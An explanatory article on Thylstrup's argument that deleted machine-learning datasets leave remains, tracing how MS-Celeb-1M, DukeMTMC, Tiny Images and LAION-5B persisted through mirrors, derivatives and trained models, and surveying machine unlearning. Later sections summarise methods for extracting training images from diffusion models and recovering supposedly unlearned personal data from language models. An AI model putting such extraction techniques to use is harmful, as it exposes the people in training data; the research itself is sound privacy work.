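# Nanna Bonde Thylstrup on deleted machine-learning datasets

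## What does Thylstrup argue about deleted datasets?

Nanna Bonde Thylstrup, a Danish media scholar, argues that the makers and users of a machine-learning dataset remain responsible for it after they delete it, because traces of the data and of the people in it persist elsewhere. She made this argument in *The Ethics and Politics of Data Sets* (2022), an article in *Media, Culture & Society*. She asks which ethical questions deletion can settle between the people who hold data and the people whom the data depict.

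Thylstrup worked on digitization and archives before turning to datasets. Her earlier books include *The Politics of Mass Digitization* (2019) and the co-edited *Uncertain Archives* (2021), a set of keyword essays on big data. She worked at Copenhagen Business School when the article appeared and has since moved to the University of Copenhagen. According to her profile there, she leads a project on data loss, which starts from the premise that turning life into data always involves losing some of it. So she does not hold that everything digital lasts forever, though a quick reading of the 2022 article might suggest it.

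A machine-learning dataset is a collection of examples that people use to train or test a model. Suppose a university lab downloads 10,000 street photographs from a photo-sharing site, labels the objects in each one and posts the collection online. Another team crops out the faces and publishes them as a separate dataset, and a company trains a pedestrian detector on the original. Then a woman in one of the photographs complains, and the lab takes the collection down. Withdrawing a dataset in this way, with or without giving a reason, is called retraction (some authors say deprecation). The face collection and the pedestrian detector are derivatives, things that other people made from the dataset, and deleting the original does not remove either one. The lab can truthfully tell the woman that it no longer holds her picture, but her face is still in the other team's collection. Roughly the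 same thing happened with two well-known image datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images.

### The argument, step by step

This account is based on the article's abstract and on Thylstrup's related work, most of it co-authored, in which she develops the same terms.

Thylstrup starts from machine learning's demand for data. Public bodies and companies have built many repositories to meet it, yet scholars seldom study the datasets themselves. People usually treat a dataset as an instrument: they load it, run a model on it and report a score. In the years before 2022, scattered research had begun to challenge this approach by trying to "bring people back in", a phrase that matches the title of a 2020 paper by Emily Denton and colleagues, *Bringing the People Back In*. Thylstrup named this research critical dataset studies. The name also appears in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine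 Learning Datasets* (2025), which refers readers to a "Critical Dataset Studies Reading List" from a research project called Knowing Machines.

Moments in Time, a dataset that Thylstrup discusses with the visual-culture scholar Daniela Agostinho, illustrates which people had gone missing. Agostinho and Thylstrup (2024) describe in *Vexed Intimacies* how researchers at MIT built it in 2018 to teach software to recognize actions. Without asking the uploaders, they scraped a million three-second clips from sites such as YouTube and Tumblr and sorted them under 339 verbs, including baking, calling and resting. The software artist Everest Pipkin watched the whole collection to make a video work, *Lacework*, and found pornography of doubtful consent, animal torture and people dying. Pipkin had assumed that the MIT team had seen most of the material, but stopped believing this. Workers on Amazon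 Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for tiny paid tasks, had seen it one clip at a time, pressing one of two keys to mark whether the verb fitted. Pipkin had once done such work for about $4 an hour, and wrote afterwards, "How many datasets my body must be contained in." The dataset therefore includes the people on camera, whoever held the camera, and the labellers, but an accuracy score doesn't record any of them.

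Thylstrup concludes by calling for an approach to datasets that relies on both "linear notions of deletion and accountability" and "iterative frameworks of remains and response-ability".

A linear view treats deletion as the end of a dataset's life. In *Ethical conundrums*, Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues (2025), who study far-right extremism, quote a passage from the article that fits this view, in which traceability lets organizations "forensically 'follow' data along a life cycle". Accountability can also be linear. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) treats recording dataset accounts as essentially bookkeeping. It borrows its life cycle from software development, asks for accounts before, during and after data collection and labelling, and uses a model of accountability that ends with a forum imposing consequences. Thylstrup's abstract does not single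 out this paper, but "linear" describes it well. Its approach is also clearly useful, because without records nobody could tell the woman in the street photograph who had downloaded the collection before it went offline.

The words "not only" in the abstract are therefore important, because Thylstrup does not reject deletion or accountability. The lab in the example was right to take the photographs down and to explain itself. She agrees that a takedown is better than leaving the data online, but she disputes the idea that the lab, and everybody who took a copy, has nothing left to do afterward.

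### A dataset as an archive

Thylstrup reads critical dataset studies through critical archival studies, the research on how power shapes what archives keep, describe, open and destroy. The comparison between datasets and archives is central to her article, but she was not the first to make it. In *Citizens' data afterlives*, a later study of Danish welfare data, Ratner and Thylstrup (2024) trace critical work on datasets to two sources. One is AI ethics, where Eun Seo Jo and Timnit Gebru argued in 2020 that datasets are archives of sociocultural data. Denton and her co-authors, among others, went on to examine where datasets come from, what standards govern their collection and which values shape them. This research has practical aims, such as fairness standards, better documentation and audits. The other source is science and technology studies, which examines how scientists and engineers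 work in practice, together with media studies and the history and philosophy of science. Researchers in these fields study the friction between disciplines that share data, or how a team decides that one dataset will train a model and another will test it. Thylstrup's own work is closer to this second tradition.

*Archives*, a 2025 handbook chapter on criminology by Thylstrup and Veel, explains what the anthropologist Ann Stoler called the archival turn. Scholars stopped treating archives only as sources and began to study them as a subject, asking who made the records and for what purpose. One of the chapter's examples is *State of Missouri v. Celia*, an 1855 case that the literary scholar Saidiya Hartman has analysed. The case records show that Celia's owner raped her repeatedly from the moment he bought her, and that she eventually killed him. The only crime on record is the killing,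 so anyone who mined that archive for data about crime would correctly count one homicide, committed by Celia, but would not count the rapes.

Thylstrup and Veel, citing the 2022 article, describe this as a shift away from seeing archives as "neutral sites of knowledge retrieval". Waldek and colleagues quote the same phrase from the article but apply it to datasets. The slip is understandable because Thylstrup wants readers to see datasets as archives.

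Something similar to the Celia problem occurs in the face-recognition tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which both of Thylstrup's co-written chapters discuss. Developers submit their systems, and the institute measures their accuracy and speed on millions of images. In 2019 Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont reported that some of the images showed exploited children, visa applicants, especially from Mexico, and people whom police had arrested and who had since died. The collection can be judged as a benchmark, by whether it is large and varied enough, but it is also an archive of abuse, border and police records, which raises the questions of how these people came to be in it and whether anyone may use their faces for this new purpose. Making the collection larger and more diverse would improve it as a benchmark but could make the problems with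 its origin and use worse.

The Danish case is less sensational and perhaps more telling, since nobody scraped anything. The researchers whom Ratner and Thylstrup followed were building a model to help social workers judge a child's risk of maltreatment. They trained it on 173,044 referrals about 90,644 children, which teachers and others had sent to municipalities to get help for individual children. The registers had no entry for "maltreatment", so the researchers used as a proxy whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within the following year. A data scientist will ask how well placement tracks maltreatment. A critical archivist will add that a placement records a decision officials made in 2016 or 2017, under the rules and fears of that time, and that the model learns to predict that decision as if it were the truth. Ratner and Thylstrup call this reuse of records from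 closed cases an afterlife of the data.

The comparison with archives is weaker in one respect. An archive normally has a keeper with a building, a catalogue and a set of rules, whom people can lobby or sue. A dataset that has scattered across file-sharing networks and private disks has no such keeper. Thylstrup and Veel want to ask who governs an archive and on what terms people may use it. If a dataset's creators have already deleted it, perhaps nobody governs it, which is awkward for a theory in which somebody should keep responding.

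### Remains and response-ability

The abstract pairs these two terms without defining them, so the explanations here come from Agostinho and Thylstrup's later chapter and from the theorists they cite there.

Media and performance theorists have written about "remains" as a concept. The short book *Remain* contains essays by Rebecca Schneider, a performance scholar, and Jussi Parikka, a media theorist. In its introduction, *Introduction. Remain × Remain(s)*, Jucan (2019) describes remains as belonging to a past that is not over. One of her examples is disposable plastic, which people throw away as though it would vanish, when it only goes somewhere else. She also counts absences as remains, including the silences in the archive of Atlantic slavery, where nobody wrote down what the captives thought or said. On that reading, a deleted dataset leaves two different kinds of remains, the surviving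 copies and the absence of the dataset itself, which makes it harder to check afterwards what was in it.

Agostinho and Thylstrup mostly mean the surviving material. They write that withdrawn data lingers in file-sharing networks, in derivatives, and as illegible traces inside models already trained on it. Thylstrup and other co-authors call this mixing of data and model "reuse entanglement". Agostinho and Thylstrup also mean the people, drawing on the archival scholar Tonia Sutherland, who points out that a person's digital remains include what others create about that person. The street photograph is an example, as the woman in it never uploaded anything herself.

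"Response-ability" is a pun that splits "responsibility" into a response and the ability to give one. Agostinho and Thylstrup take the spelling from Schneider, though it is also familiar from the feminist theorists Donna Haraway and Karen Barad. Schneider's central scene, as Jucan retells it, is an encounter with a small bone disk in the basement of a museum in Rhode Island. The disk dates back to the Roman Empire, and people have passed it from hand to hand ever since. Whoever holds it now joins a call and response with everyone who held it before. For Schneider, the living call the past to account and are also called on to answer it.

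Accountability for a dataset falls on whoever did something. The lab collected the photographs, so the lab must explain. Response-ability would also extend to the company with the pedestrian detector and to a student who finds an old copy on a hard drive in ten years' time. Neither of them wronged the woman, but both hold remains of the dataset, and on this view that is enough to give her some claim on them. This also makes the framework iterative, because the claim arises again with each new holder and each new use.

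The claim's meaning is much less clear. Agostinho and Thylstrup follow the anthropologist Sareeta Amrute in seeing ethics as "maintaining relationships" rather than as a set of rules, and they admire *Lacework* because Pipkin acknowledges the remains in machine-learning systems without trying to clear them out. This describes an attitude but does not tell the student with the hard drive whether to wipe it, report it or try to find the people in the pictures. And because the duty has no point of completion, nobody can be shown to have failed it.

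Waldek and her colleagues give some idea of this attitude in practice. They wanted to study material hackers had stolen from two far-right platforms, Iron March and Gab, including more than 40 million Gab posts. They documented how the data had reached them, which is the linear part, and decided that this alone did not meet an ethical threshold for stolen data. So they repeatedly re-examined their reasons for studying these users at all and their own position as researchers committed to liberal values. They also replaced usernames with coded references and obtained a waiver of consent from their university's ethics committee. They eventually used the data and listed traceability as a subject that still needs research.

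## What happened after MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images were withdrawn?

People kept sharing and using data from both. Copies stayed on a file-sharing site, and researchers routinely used smaller or cleaned-up versions. In the autumn of 2026, more than seven years after Microsoft took MS-Celeb-1M down, face-recognition researchers were still publishing work that used its images. It is harder to say how much the way the datasets were withdrawn is to blame, because their creators behaved very differently and nobody has properly counted the later use of Tiny Images.

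### Three withdrawals

Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 to speed up work on face recognition. It held about 10 million photographs of nearly 100,000 people, taken from the web without their permission. The researchers also distributed another 900,000 names without pictures so that other teams could search for those faces themselves. Most of the people in the dataset were American and British actors, but the artist and researcher Adam Harvey, who investigated it with Jules LaPlace, also found 798 journalists. His page *MS-Celeb-1M (MS1M)* also lists critics of surveillance such as Shoshana Zuboff, whose name Microsoft had supplied without a picture.

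In *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created "In the Wild"*, Harvey (2021) describes how he traced a dataset's users by collecting papers that cited it, reading them to check that the researchers would have needed to download the images, and mapping their institutions. He left out papers that only used a pre-trained model, since that doesn't prove anyone had the images. The users of MS-Celeb-1M still included IBM, Hitachi, the Chinese surveillance suppliers SenseTime and Megvii, and China's National University of Defense Technology.

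The Financial Times reported on these findings in April 2019, and Microsoft removed the dataset within days without announcing it. In June the newspaper asked why. Microsoft answered that a former employee had run the site for academic purposes and that the company had retired it "because the research challenge is over", according to *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, The Irish Times' reprint of the resulting story. Adam Greenfield, a technology writer whose face was in the collection, told the Financial Times that he was "in no sense a public person".

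DukeMTMC ("multi-target, multi-camera") was withdrawn at about the same time, after the same investigation. It was meant for testing software that follows people from one camera to the next. The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019) reports that eight cameras on the Duke University campus each recorded 85 minutes of video on one day in March 2014, capturing around 2,000 students. Harvey found more than 90 research projects in China that acknowledged using the footage in 2018 alone.

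Carlo Tomasi, one of the dataset's creators, apologized in *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), a letter to the student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle. He had put up posters with contact details for anyone who wanted their data erased, and nobody wrote. But he had departed from the university ethics board's guidance by recording outdoors rather than indoors and by releasing the data without protections. His explanation is far better than Microsoft's, but unfortunately it appeared in a campus newspaper, while anyone who tried the dataset's own web address got an error.

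Tiny Images was older and much larger. *80 million tiny images*, by Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, describes 79,302,017 pictures, each shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and loosely labelled with one of 75,062 nouns from WordNet, a lexical database. Some of the nouns were slurs. In June 2020 Vinay Prabhu, chief scientist at a start-up, and Abeba Birhane, then a doctoral student in Dublin, published an audit. VentureBeat reported that they had found nearly 2,000 images under the N-word, labels such as "rape suspect", and photographs taken up women's skirts. They also objected to how the images were collected, pointing out in SFI's press release about Birhane's work, *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020), that nobody had consented to the use of these images, some of which showed children.

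The three creators replied with a public letter, which TNW (2020) quoted at length. They apologized, explained where the slurs had come from, and said that the pictures were so many and so small that even inspecting them by hand could not guarantee a clean dataset. They promised never to put it back online and asked everyone to stop using it and delete their copies. Prabhu and Birhane had suggested a milder step, reviewing the labels for people, as the makers of ImageNet, another large image collection, had done.

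Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, compared six full or partial withdrawals and found that only the Tiny Images team had publicly told people not to use the data. The website of MegaFace, another face dataset, said the challenge had met its goals, a reason much like Microsoft's. This explanation apparently appeared soon after a New York Times investigation had raised a possible breach of Illinois privacy law. Luccioni and her co-authors assume that people who keep using such data do so in good faith. They think researchers often can't find out which datasets have been withdrawn by their creators, or why.

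### How much use continued

The most careful count comes from three Princeton researchers, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*. They studied MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC and Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 face dataset that its creators never withdrew. They listed each dataset's derivatives and gathered the papers that cited any of the datasets or derivatives. Peng then read a sample of 946 papers to record which had used the data.

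Peng and colleagues sampled about 20% of the papers citing the two withdrawn datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC. In the sampled papers from 2020, the year after both withdrawals, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives and 73 of DukeMTMC or its derivatives. Multiplying by five gives a crude estimate of roughly 270 and 365 uses that year. Peng and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because they kept finding derivatives missing from their list. They also looked mainly at published research, so they would have missed most use by companies. They did not count uses of Tiny Images, so they could not test whether withdrawing a dataset with a frank letter reduces later use more than withdrawing it silently.

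The study found that the original MS-Celeb-1M was still easy to download, while the team could not find the original DukeMTMC anywhere. In that narrow sense, Tomasi's takedown worked. Yet DukeMTMC had more recorded uses in 2020 than MS-Celeb-1M. Derivatives appear to be the reason. An earlier post by the same team, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, reported that of 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after the takedown, at least 116 used a derivative.

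### How the data stayed in circulation

The simplest route was a mirror, a full copy that someone else posts online. MS-Celeb-1M appeared on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research files directly between users' computers, less than two months after Microsoft removed it. Harvey counted 44 downloads by 10 June 2019. The listing, *MS-Celeb-1M* (2016), was still up in June 2026, with about 246 gigabytes of files, a blank licence field and no notice of withdrawal. Google Dataset Search also points to it. The full *Tiny Images Dataset* (2020) was on the same site in May 2026, with its original description and no mention of the creators' letter. A listing doesn't prove that anybody is still sharing the files, but a newcomer could find the dataset there and never learn that its makers had asked people to delete it.

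Derivative datasets mattered more for everyday research. DukeMTMC-reID consists of images of pedestrians cropped from the Duke footage to train software to recognize the same person on different cameras. Tomasi wrote that his group had no interest in identifying people, but this derivative became much more popular than the original. Other researchers made Racial Faces in the Wild by running faces from MS-Celeb-1M through Megvii's software and sorting people into four racial groups according to the software's scores.

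CIFAR-10 is a more difficult case because it is less troubling. It contains 60,000 pictures from Tiny Images in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, with labels that its makers produced independently. Many students have trained their first image classifier on it. When Tiny Images was withdrawn in 2020, CIFAR-10 and its sibling CIFAR-100 stayed up, and Luccioni and colleagues described both as active in 2022. The same year, Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023), in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, examined popular image-related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the 116 projects that stated which data they used, ten used CIFAR, making it the fifth most common choice.

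There is a decent argument for keeping CIFAR-10 after the withdrawal of Tiny Images, and a weaker one for keeping CIFAR-100. In their letter, Tiny Images' creators gave two main reasons for withdrawing it, offensive content and a collection too big to check. Neither applies well to CIFAR-10, which has its own harmless labels, no class for people, and few enough pictures for one person to look through. Prabhu and Birhane's complaint about consent still applies, at least for the photographers, and it is stronger for CIFAR-100, which has classes for babies, boys, girls, men and women. Luccioni and her co-authors object that researchers don't systematically re-examine related datasets when a parent dataset is withdrawn, which leaves users to guess whether the original objections still apply.

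Many people didn't need the images because they could download a model already trained on them. Peng's team found 21 GitHub repositories with models pre-trained on MS-Celeb-1M, 20 of which were still available after the withdrawal. Eighteen had licences that allowed commercial use, although Microsoft had released the dataset for non-commercial research only.

Microsoft's licence had also prohibited people from sharing the dataset or anything derived from it. The licence was on the website, so when Microsoft deleted the site, it deleted the official copy of the licence, but other people still had copies of the face images. Harvey told the Financial Times that the data was now "completely disassociated from any licensing, rules or controls".

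The lack of a clear notice probably made all this worse. In October 2019 a workshop at a major computer-vision conference gave contestants cropped faces from MS-Celeb-1M and offered prize money from Huawei. The following month a paper co-written by a Microsoft researcher called the dataset "publicly available", and the project released a smaller version of it. Perhaps the people involved knew about the removal and didn't think it mattered, since Microsoft had never told anyone to stop using the dataset.

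### A later search that found only four projects

Chen and colleagues provide the main evidence on the other side. On 10 December 2022, they could find only four GitHub projects that still used MS-Celeb-1M. They compared this with the 21 in Peng's study and concluded that use of withdrawn datasets was falling.

The two counts measure different things. Chen's team first searched GitHub for the names of withdrawn datasets and found only repositories for cleaning the data. They then searched Google for each name plus the word "GitHub". For MS-Celeb-1M, they found 13 repositories this way and judged four to be machine-learning systems using the dataset. Peng and colleagues started instead from six kinds of model that researchers commonly train on these faces, and looked for repositories offering them. A project whose page mentions only "MS1MV2", the name of a popular cleaned version, could easily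 be in Peng's count but not Chen's.

Some of the fall may still be real, since projects end and their owners delete them. Fewer people may also have been using the dataset under its original name, which had become embarrassing. To show that overall use had fallen, somebody would have to repeat Peng's search, including derivatives, because the keyword search cannot show this. Chen's team found two systems using Tiny Images and two using DukeMTMC, but without an earlier figure from the same method, these numbers reveal little about any trend.

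### MS-Celeb-1M in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers also show that derived datasets can remain available after the original is withdrawn. In a table of face datasets, *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) lists MS-Celeb-1M as unavailable but MS1MV2, which contains 5.8 million of its images, as available. The paper notes that CVPR and ICCV, two leading computer-vision conferences, now caution researchers against using retracted data.

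Researchers have practical reasons to keep using withdrawn datasets. *FunFace* (2026), which proposes a new way of training face-recognition models, acknowledges the withdrawal but still reports results on MS-Celeb-derived data "to enable fair comparison with prior work". It is hard for one team to stop alone, because if every earlier method has a score on these faces, a team that refuses to use them can't show that its method is better. Each new score also gives the next team the same reason to use them.

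Even work on privacy relies on the data. *Protego* (2025) presents a tool for protecting people's photographs from face search. The researchers tested it on models that a snooper could download for free, including one trained on MS1MV2, a dataset whose images come from MS-Celeb-1M. *How Private is Private?* (2026), a benchmark for methods that disguise faces, also uses MS1MV2 as a source. It describes the dataset as research-only and acknowledges both the origin of the images and that the people in them did not individually consent. The researchers behind the benchmark knew this history, so better information alone would not have stopped them from using the dataset.

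Other researchers are still maintaining the withdrawn data. *Different Defects, Different Effects* (2026) reports an audit of MS1MV3, another cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, that found duplicates, badly cropped faces and individuals labelled as several people. Correcting these faults maintained or improved recognition accuracy with less training.

*Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) checked how far face datasets overlap with WebFace42M, a large training collection. It flagged 82,780 of the roughly 93,400 identities in MS1MV3, a derivative of MS-Celeb-1M. The matching depends on a similarity threshold, so some of these matches will be mistakes. But if the figure is even roughly right, deleting every copy of MS-Celeb-1M and its derivatives would still leave most of the same people in another training set.

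These papers establish that use continues and say nothing about how common it is. The only systematic count remains the one for 2020.

### Withdrawals since then

LAION-5B was a list of links to about five billion captioned web images. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that it was taken down in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material among the images. In August 2024 its developers released a replacement without the links to the material he had detected, and they stated the reason for the change. By then, the makers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen had trained image generators on parts of the original. Other researchers had also released a successor called CommonPool before the takedown. It draws on the same web archive and overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. This doesn't establish that CommonPool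 contains the same illegal images, but the changes to LAION-5B did not alter CommonPool.

Hong and colleagues also mention someone who found their medical records through LAION-5B and asked for them to be removed. One of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, since the creators hosted none. The reply was accurate but helped this person no more than the lab's answer had helped the woman in the street photograph.

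In July 2026 Kaggle, a site where people share datasets, removed a dataset of face images that supposedly showed stroke patients. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that it included celebrities and people with Bell's palsy, a different condition. The statistician Adrian Barnett had told Kaggle that the dataset was scientific nonsense, but Kaggle didn't remove it. He then matched four of the pictures, some apparently of a child, to a dental journal, and the journal's copyright complaint got the dataset removed. Kaggle's page now shows an error and no explanation. One journal has retracted a paper that relied on the images, but at least two other papers published in 2026 used them.

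Barnett had also criticized a second stroke dataset on the site, and that dataset is still online. In July, researchers defended using it in a new study because it was "widely adopted", citing more than 100 research articles, a figure they took from Barnett's critique.

Clear notices seem to do little good unless the people who assemble the next dataset check for them. Retractions of scientific papers should be easier to find than notices about withdrawn datasets, because journals publish them and a public database collects them. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific texts for training language models. He estimates that about 12,200 of them are in it, and that for 79% of these nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. His matching method failed its first check, though he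 then measured its precision on 150 new cases and found 145 correct. An AI model did the reading, which also weakens the estimate. All of these papers had been retracted before December 2022, and anyone could have looked up the notices.

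## Do a dataset's traces survive inside the models trained on it?

Yes, although researchers have measured only some of them. Destroying every copy of MS-Celeb-1M and every dataset made from it would not change how well the face-recognition models already built with those images work. Thylstrup and three co-authors have argued that nobody can really follow or contain data once it has been used in machine learning. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that the traces are hard to follow and hard to remove.

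### How training leaves a trace

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations, controlled by adjustable numbers called weights. A face-recognition network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, a kind of faceprint. ArcFace, a well-known open-source system, produces 512 numbers. Developers want two pictures of the same person to produce similar faceprints, and pictures of two different people to produce different ones. During training, the program feeds in some labelled photographs and measures how far the results are from that goal. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, a step called backpropagation, and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this process a great many times with further photographs.

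During training, each picture slightly changes a huge number of the model's weights, and other pictures then change the same weights again. The finished model contains no folder of photographs, and a developer can't identify which weights belong to one woman's face.

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so developers often reuse the weights of one that someone else has trained. They download the model, keep its early layers and train the rest on their own pictures, which is called fine-tuning. A shop that fine-tunes a model trained on MS-Celeb-1M to recognize its staff may never have held a picture from that dataset, but it starts from weights those pictures shaped. Luccioni and colleagues warn that researchers often overestimate how much fine-tuning changes a model.

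Dulhanty and Wong (2020), in *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*, tested directly whether a model recognizes people better if they were in its training data. They used a version of the face recognition model ArcFace that a group at Imperial College London had trained on a cleaned-up MS-Celeb-1M, with about 5.2 million images of 93,431 people. They chose 1,000 people whose names were in the training data and 1,000 whose names were not, with 50 photographs of each. For each test, they hid one photograph among more than a million pictures of other people, gave the model another photograph of the same person and asked for the closest match. It ranked the right picture first 79.71% of the time for people in the training data and 75.73% of the time for the others. The gap was nearly seven percentage points for women and just over one for men.

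These people weren't assigned to the training data at random, so some of the difference may have other causes. Dulhanty and Wong had no information on skin type, for example. Nor could anyone use an average gap of four points to determine whether a particular person had been in the dataset. Still, the people in MS-Celeb-1M seem to have become slightly easier to identify among many faces, and Microsoft's takedown of the dataset didn't change that.

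### The argument about reuse entanglements

In 2022, the same year as her article on deleted datasets, Thylstrup published a more theoretical one, *Politics of data reuse in machine learning systems*, with Kristian Bondo Hansen, Mikkel Flyverbom and Louise Amoore. They object to the way governments and companies encourage the reuse of data while promising to trace where it came from and to sort good datasets from bad. They think this approach rests on three mistaken assumptions.

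One assumption is that reuse is linear, meaning that one person uses data for one purpose and someone else later uses them for another. Training doesn't follow such a clean sequence. Each pass through a network also produces new data, such as error corrections, which the program needs for its next adjustment. Another assumption is that data are raw and discrete, like parts an engineer can move from one machine to another. The last is that reuse is politically neutral. Here the article discusses a British government plan to open family doctors' records to researchers and companies. People mostly worried about new uses of the records, but a company can also use them to refine its models. If it later deleted the records, it would presumably keep the improved models.

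To replace these assumptions, Thylstrup and her co-authors turn to Karen Barad, a feminist theorist who draws on quantum physics. Barad holds that things acquire their boundaries through their relations, rather than existing separately first and then interacting. Barad calls this process "intra-action". Applied to machine learning, it means that "the data" and "the model" take shape through their relation to each other. A holiday snapshot, for instance, becomes a training example with a label and a correct answer only within an arrangement of software, labellers and goals. The authors call the result a "reuse entanglement".

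Their most memorable image comes from a leaked document by privacy engineers at Facebook, who compared users' data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake and asked, "How do you put that ink back in the bottle?" But the lake stood for the company's open data systems and open culture, not the weights of a model. Facebook had built systems "with open borders" and could no longer control where data went inside them. That is a failure of design and record-keeping, and a more careful company could avoid some of it. The mixing inside a neural network has a different cause and happens however good the records are.

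The article concludes that it is a "fundamental fallacy" to think anyone can follow, contain and control data in machine learning. Technical researchers largely agree when it comes to a single example inside a finished model. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that there is no way to cleanly identify and delete one training example from a model's weights. They add that developers can treat the training dataset like a database before training starts. Developers can therefore find out what the woman's photograph changed by training a second model without it and comparing the two, though they need more than one run of each because training involves chance. Barad's vocabulary treats the data as inseparable from the start, which makes it hard to see that they only become very hard to separate after training.

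### Three afterlives of Danish records

Ratner and Thylstrup followed the Danish project on child maltreatment from 2021 to 2023 and found three "afterlives" of citizens' data, only one of which necessarily leaves traces in a model's weights.

The referrals from teachers and others, and related records from child protection services, became the ground truth, the examples that define a correct answer. The team developed the model on 70% of these data and tested it on the other 30%, as if they were new cases.

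The researchers kept health records out of the training data because they believed that a municipal tool could not legally use them. They later used these records to validate the model by checking whether children with high risk scores also had more fractures, damaged teeth or mental illness.

The remaining trace concerned fairness. The team left gender and ethnicity out of the model, then used them to test its scores for bias. The model did include age, and Therese Moreau, a bachelor's student, noticed how this affected the scores. For a child who had suffered sexual abuse, the model gave a risk score of 7 at age two, 9 at ten and 10 at twelve. Danish authorities more often place older children outside the home, and the model had reproduced this pattern. The researchers responded by ranking children only against others of the same age.

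A child's dental record may therefore have helped persuade the researchers that their model worked, even if the record was never used in training. Retraining the model without that record would change nothing, because the record influenced people's decisions. An afterlife in this sense is broader than a technical trace, and no software could remove it. But the case also suggests that people can sometimes follow data into a model. The team knew which records it had used and from which months, and an outsider traced a skewed score to a single variable. The researchers have since abandoned testing the model on real cases because of doubts about its legality.

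### Getting the examples back out

Researchers can sometimes recover training examples from a model. Hong and colleagues describe attacks in which someone types a caption from the training data into Stable Diffusion or Google's Imagen and gets an image almost identical to the original. Both were trained on parts of LAION-5B before its withdrawal. Other researchers have extracted personal information from ChatGPT.

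*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) summarizes the standard attack on image generators, developed by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. They selected the 350,000 most-duplicated training examples and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all. A generator normally produces varied pictures for the same caption, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected a copy and checked it against the training data.

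Their work also recovered 1,280 training images from CIFAR-10, the small collection drawn from Tiny Images. Models have therefore reproduced pictures from a withdrawn dataset, though only about 2% of CIFAR-10. The researchers needed several models trained on different parts of the data and a searchable copy of the training set. If every copy of a dataset disappeared, a model might still produce one of its pictures, but proving where the picture came from would be much harder.

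Luccioni and her co-authors mention "radioactive" data, which are images with changes too small to see. Dataset makers can use these changes to help detect whether someone trained a model on the images. They have to make the changes before releasing the images, so the method can't help with copies already in circulation.

### How well does unlearning work?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model while keeping its other abilities. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three results that people often confuse. A lab can delete the woman's photograph from its disk, stop the model from naming her, or change the model so that her photograph no longer affects it. A lab that has done one has not necessarily done the others.

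Exact unlearning is the strictest version. Let D be the training data, F the examples to forget and A the training procedure. Because training involves chance, A(D) is a distribution of possible models, some more likely than others. Unlearning is exact if the altered model comes from the same distribution as A(D without F), the models trained without ever using F. A few answers that suggest the model has forgotten F cannot show this.

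The sure way to meet the definition is to remove F and retrain from scratch. Bogen and her co-authors say that this is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. The developer must also still have the rest of the data and be able to find everything that belongs in F. It may be unclear, for example, whether a deletion request covers photographs in which the woman is standing in the background. A retrained model can still make guesses about her from what it learned about similar people, but those guesses aren't traces of her data.

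Some unlearning methods use less computation by adjusting the existing model instead of training a new one. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, Canadian postcode and social insurance number, and trained language models until the models could reproduce every detail. They then applied each method to make the models unlearn some of these details.

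Many of these methods work by making the right answer extremely unlikely. One model produced nonsense when asked for a forgotten postcode, and appeared to have lost the information completely. But Canadian postcodes alternate letters and digits, so the researchers restricted the model to the right kind of character at each position and chose the least likely one each time. This recovered about 97% of the postcode information, because the method had made the correct characters the least likely. The same technique gave no advantage on a model trained without the data. Another method taught the model to give answers such as "I don't know", but when the researchers allowed it only plausible years, it gave the forgotten birth years with an average error of less than a year.

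The 97% figure should be read with some caution because it is scored by individual character and the postcode test covered only five invented people. One of the five methods, negative preference optimization, also held up considerably better, although a wider search still got closer to the true postcodes than random guessing did. The testers had full access to the model, which ordinary chatbot users lack but anyone who downloads a pre-trained face model has. Peng's team found many such models still online after MS-Celeb-1M was gone. This experiment can't show whether unlearning fails in the same way for face recognition.

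*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that researchers have repeatedly recovered information that language models were supposed to have forgotten by rephrasing a question or translating it into another language. Xu and colleagues, who reviewed research up to August 2026, conclude that testing a model alone is not enough to show that information is gone from the larger system around it, including search indexes and stored memories, or that it will not return after later updates. They also note that comparing a model before and after unlearning may reveal what its developers removed.

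### When a regulator orders a model deleted

A cruder solution is to delete the whole model. In January 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Everalbum, which made the photo-storage app Ever. According to the complaint, Everalbum had turned on face recognition by default for most users while telling them it would ask first. It had also kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. Between 2017 and 2019 it had combined millions of faces from users' photographs with faces from public datasets to make four datasets for developing its face-recognition technology. It used one of these for both the app and the face-recognition services it sold to businesses.

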